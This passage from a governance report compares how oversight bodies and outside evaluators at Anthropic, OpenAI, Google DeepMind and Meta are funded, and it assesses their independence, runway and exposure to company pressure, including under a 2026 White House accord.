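| How much does the body get? | An annual budget, set against a list of planned work | A sum that pays for meetings but not for testing |
| How long is the company bound to pay? | A signed trust agreement or contract with payment dates | An announcement of what the company "expects" to spend |
| Who approves the spending? | The body's operating agreement | The company's finance department approves each invoice |
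| Who hires the staff? | Bylaws and employment contracts | The company lends its own employees |
| What happens when the money runs out? | A clause on refilling the fund or giving notice | The company will decide at the time |
| How long is the runway? | Recent audited accounts and next year's budget | Less than a year |
| What can the public see? | The agreement, the accounts and a list of conflicts of interest | Only the company's own description |

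The trustees of Meta's Oversight Board approve its spending and its director hires the staff, but Meta alone decides whether to provide any funding after 2028.

An outsider should also ask what share of a hired firm's income comes from the company it reviews. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an assessor could come to rely on regular contracts from one AI company. They add that assessors often hire from AI companies, and that these recruits may still own shares they can't yet sell. So even a firm that earns little from an AI company could employ people with a financial stake in it.

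When a company hasn't published a document, the fair entry is "not disclosed", because outsiders can't give the company credit for a promise they can't read. A missing document isn't evidence of bad faith, since companies keep contracts private for ordinary reasons, such as a confidentiality clause that a lawyer copied from the last deal.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are a small group of outsiders, elects a majority of the company's directors. Like Meta's trust, it is a Delaware purpose trust, but it holds a share in the company, whereas Meta's holds money. The share has no claim on profits and the trustees can't sell it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust's existence therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic has set any money aside.

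Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted such a trust. Shareholders elect directors and can sue them, so directors tend to put shareholders first. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining, but AI could also do great harm or good to people who never deal with the company. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to someone who would consider those people and had no financial interest in the company.

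Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, give the clearest account of its resources in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under a contract with the company, the trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse on some grounds, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a "clearly unreasonable expense" that plainly exceeds the benefit. Neither this account nor Anthropic's own gives a budget or identifies who pays the trustees, their staff or their advisers. The contract suggests that the company pays for most of what the Trust uses.

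One advantage of a right to request resources over a yearly grant is that the trustees don't have to guess in advance what they will need. If they doubted the safety case for a new model and asked for a limited outside audit costing $300,000 to $600,000, Anthropic could hardly call the request clearly unreasonable. A permanent technical staff of ten would be easier to refuse, since it would cost about $4.6 million a year at AVERI's cost per person. In either case, the trustees would have to tell the company what they wanted to investigate before they could start, and the company would make the initial decision on the request.

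The Trust seems to need no budget for most of its work, which is choosing good people. Voting for directors is free, and Anthropic doesn't expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. But the Trust also has to judge whether those directors are handling dangerous models well, which will be hard if the company supplies all the Trust's information.

Unlike Meta's Board, the Trust has power over its funder. If the company unreasonably refused to pay for a study, the trustees could replace some of the directors responsible. But Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the Trust elects only four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote. One of the Trust's four seats also needs further approval, which HeadTopics describes as consent from the board's nominating committee. HeadTopics expects the founders to control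 that committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. The trustees can therefore fill only three seats freely, the same number as the shareholders.

Anthropic's trustees are much better protected against removal than Meta's. They serve one-year terms, but the other trustees decide on renewals, and Anthropic has a right only to be notified in advance and consulted. A trustee who had fallen out with the others could still be denied renewal. Anthropic said in January 2026 that trustees have no financial stake in the company. That statement rules out shares but doesn't settle whether trustees receive a fee.

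The Trust has weaker protection against lawsuits and changes to its rules. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Trustees should answer to someone, but this lets the company sue the people who oversee it. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" for an experiment that it isn't ready to recommend to others. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

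loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* on 7 October that the trust agreement wasn't public and that the Trust had no duty to file it. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public later that month. It has also begun a yearly report on its public mission, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026), which ends with a commentary by the Trust. In two sentences of that commentary, the trustees could state what they spent in the past year and whether the company had refused them anything.

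### Committees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change. Delaware's conditions kept the committee inside the nonprofit, with the power to halt a model's release, and kept its chair off the company's board. These conditions are firmer than a company's promises because a public official can enforce them.

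The Foundation also came out of the reorganisation with about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. A board's annual budget of $15 million would be about 0.01% of that. OpenAI argued that under this arrangement the nonprofit would have more to give away as the company grew.

The Foundation is funded by an enormous gift of company shares, so a committee that delays a profitable launch may make the Foundation poorer. This would barely affect the committee's budget, since even a 90% fall in the shares' value would leave the Foundation with $13 billion. It could matter more to the people who approve that budget. At the time of the reorganisation, almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would be deciding how much to spend on checking products they were also responsible for selling.

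The Foundation's wealth therefore matters less than how much of it the committee can spend without asking permission. A good arrangement would give the committee a budget fixed for several years and the right to hire engineers and lawyers whom the company doesn't employ. No amount of Foundation money would make up for a committee of busy directors who relied on the company's own safety staff for every briefing.

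Google funds Google DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee by paying its members' salaries. The committee has no money of its own, so most of the test doesn't apply to it, but it fails the part on staffing.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days. Anthropic now has two kinds of embedded evaluators, funded from different sources.

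Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it has said it prefers pooled or government funding. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This is an expectation rather than a binding commitment, and it covers AI safety in general. If 5% of Anthropic's $1 billion went to embedded evaluation, that would be $10 million a year, about the cost of the cheaper kind of board. The announcement doesn't include the fee or the length of the evaluators' contract.

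The $1 billion also raises a concern about Accenture's independence, because Accenture is investing alongside the company it evaluates and already runs a joint business group with it. That gives it more at stake than one client's fees, which a firm of its size could easily afford to lose.

METR charges nothing. In October it placed six of its staff at Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for a few categories such as customer data and model design. Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance but can't veto publication, and METR may say so publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

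At the cost per person estimated earlier for METR, a team of six would cost $1 million to $2.3 million a year. Placing one at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people and cost $6 million to $14 million a year. The $71 million that METR raised in 2026 would cover this for at least five years if METR did nothing else. Staffing the teams would be harder than funding them, since 36 people could be most of METR's staff.

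Some of the proposed security rules would also affect funding. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable, because an evaluator who moves between rivals could carry trade secrets. But if the rule covered whole evaluation firms, a firm that charges fees could have only one embedded client at a time and would depend on it much more. A rule that covered only individuals would create less dependence. METR already works roughly this way, since its embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

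Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks pay for some of those examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gets most of its money from fees it charges them. But the regulator sets the fee and chooses the examiner, and a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a report. Accenture has none of these protections. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it is there by invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw.

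OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with evaluators in October, when CNBC reported that nobody had settled how to fund such work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" OpenAI signed with four evaluators the following month, including Apollo Research, whose terms prevent the removal of unfavourable findings. Even with that clause, Apollo would be far more exposed to pressure from OpenAI if it received a fee that OpenAI renewed every quarter than if it were unpaid. Outsiders would need to see the payment terms to know whether and how Apollo is paid.

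### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 commits each signatory to four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the main wording. The companies will monitor their models, empower an internal team to check that the controls are effective, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of directors oversee it all. None of these commitments specifies a budget, a payer or a minimum period.

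A developer could therefore meet the accord quite cheaply by hiring a friendly firm for one limited audit at $300,000 and naming three existing directors to the committee. It could then hire a different firm the next year. The accord would allow this, though nothing suggests that any signatory plans to do it.

The companies say they signed because these controls are critical to a safe future whether or not the law requires them, and they accept that it "may make sense to codify" the steps later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves, and Trump has praised their self-policing. The terms don't cover payment, which is unsurprising in a short list of principles. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and could address funding at those meetings.

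The committee of directors raises a different problem, which is how its members are paid. Companies often pay directors in shares to align them with the shareholders, as Anthropic notes in its own description of corporate law. That makes sense for most of a director's work, but a safety committee may have to recommend delaying a model that would raise the share price. Paying its members a fixed cash fee for committee work would be an easy improvement.

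Anthropic has a safety and risk committee that might fit the accord. The Standard names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both held seats elected by the Trust in October, according to loops. So they could answer to a body with no financial interest in Anthropic while Anthropic pays them as directors.

US securities law already has a rule that could be applied to the committee's spending. After Enron and WorldCom, Congress made the audit committee of each listed company, which consists of independent directors, responsible for hiring the financial auditor. The committee can also hire its own advisers, and the company has to pay whatever the committee decides it needs for both. A safety committee with the same right could commission a second evaluation without asking the executives whose launch it might delay.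 The evaluator would still depend on the company's money, but it would no longer be hired by the managers with the most reason to want a lenient report.

### The results side by side

Meta's trust is in the table for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who pays, and how much | How long, and what runway | Who controls spending and staff | When the money runs out | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
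| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Payer and budget not stated in the two founding accounts | No fixed period; trustees ask for resources as needed | Trustees choose their successors; the company can refuse clearly unreasonable costs | The founding accounts describe no separate fund | Voting rights; the trust agreement was private on 7 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Part of the OpenAI Foundation, which owned about a quarter of OpenAI in October 2025 | The Foundation's shares have no end date, but their value moves with the company | The Foundation's board, which overlapped heavily with the company's in 2025 | The Foundation could sell shares | The attorneys general's conditions |
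| Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee | Google, through salaries | As long as Google keeps it | Google | Google decides | Its role |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic; fee not disclosed in the announcement | Not disclosed in the announcement | Accenture employs the evaluators | Anthropic can decline to renew | The joint business and the direct payment |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; about $1m–2.3m a year (estimate) | METR raised $71m in six months of 2026 | METR, within the access Anthropic allows | METR has to find donors | METR's funding policy and its right to publish |
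| OpenAI's four evaluators | Unsettled in October 2026; depends on the contracts since signed | Depends on each contract | The evaluators, within the access OpenAI allows | Depends on each contract | Apollo's publication terms |
| Accord: outside auditor | The accord doesn't specify | No minimum period | The company picks the auditor | No rule | The accord's text |
| Accord: board committee | The accord doesn't specify | No minimum period | The company's board picks the members | No rule | The accord's text |
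| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Funded through 2028 | Trustees, co-chairs and an executive director | Meta decides | The agreement, but not the accounts |

The arrangements fall short mostly on what happens when the money runs out. Anthropic's trustees and METR have good protection for their people, and METR has money that Anthropic doesn't control. But as far as the published terms show, none of the arrangements obliges a developer to refill a fund or to give notice before it stops paying.

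### Money a developer can't take back

Of these arrangements, only Meta's trust holds cash that a frontier developer has handed over for oversight and can't withdraw. The trust pays for reviewing posts on social networks, not for testing Meta's AI models. For frontier models, the closest equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation's shares, which the company can't simply take back. But the Foundation can spend its wealth on anything within its charitable mission, so the committee's funding still depends on the Foundation's board.

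Anthropic's accounts of its Trust and its evaluators describe no fund of this kind, though the company could easily afford one. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in November 2026. A five-year spend-down fund for a board costing $15 million a year would need $71 million, or about 0.06% of that amount.

HeadTopics reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, though the company hasn't presented it as a fund for oversight. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard said Anthropic expected, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion, and a thousandth of that would pay for the five-year board. However, evaluators paid from the fund would need cash, not shares.

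Developers sign binding contracts years ahead when a supplier insists. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic's contracts for Google's cloud computing total $111 billion, payable "regardless of actual usage". Cloud companies ask for such terms because they have to build data centres before the customer needs them. Evaluators face a similar problem on a smaller scale, since they must recruit scarce engineers and biologists long before a model is ready to test. They could reasonably ask for the same kind of contract, with a fixed sum due each year whatever they find and however many models the developer releases.
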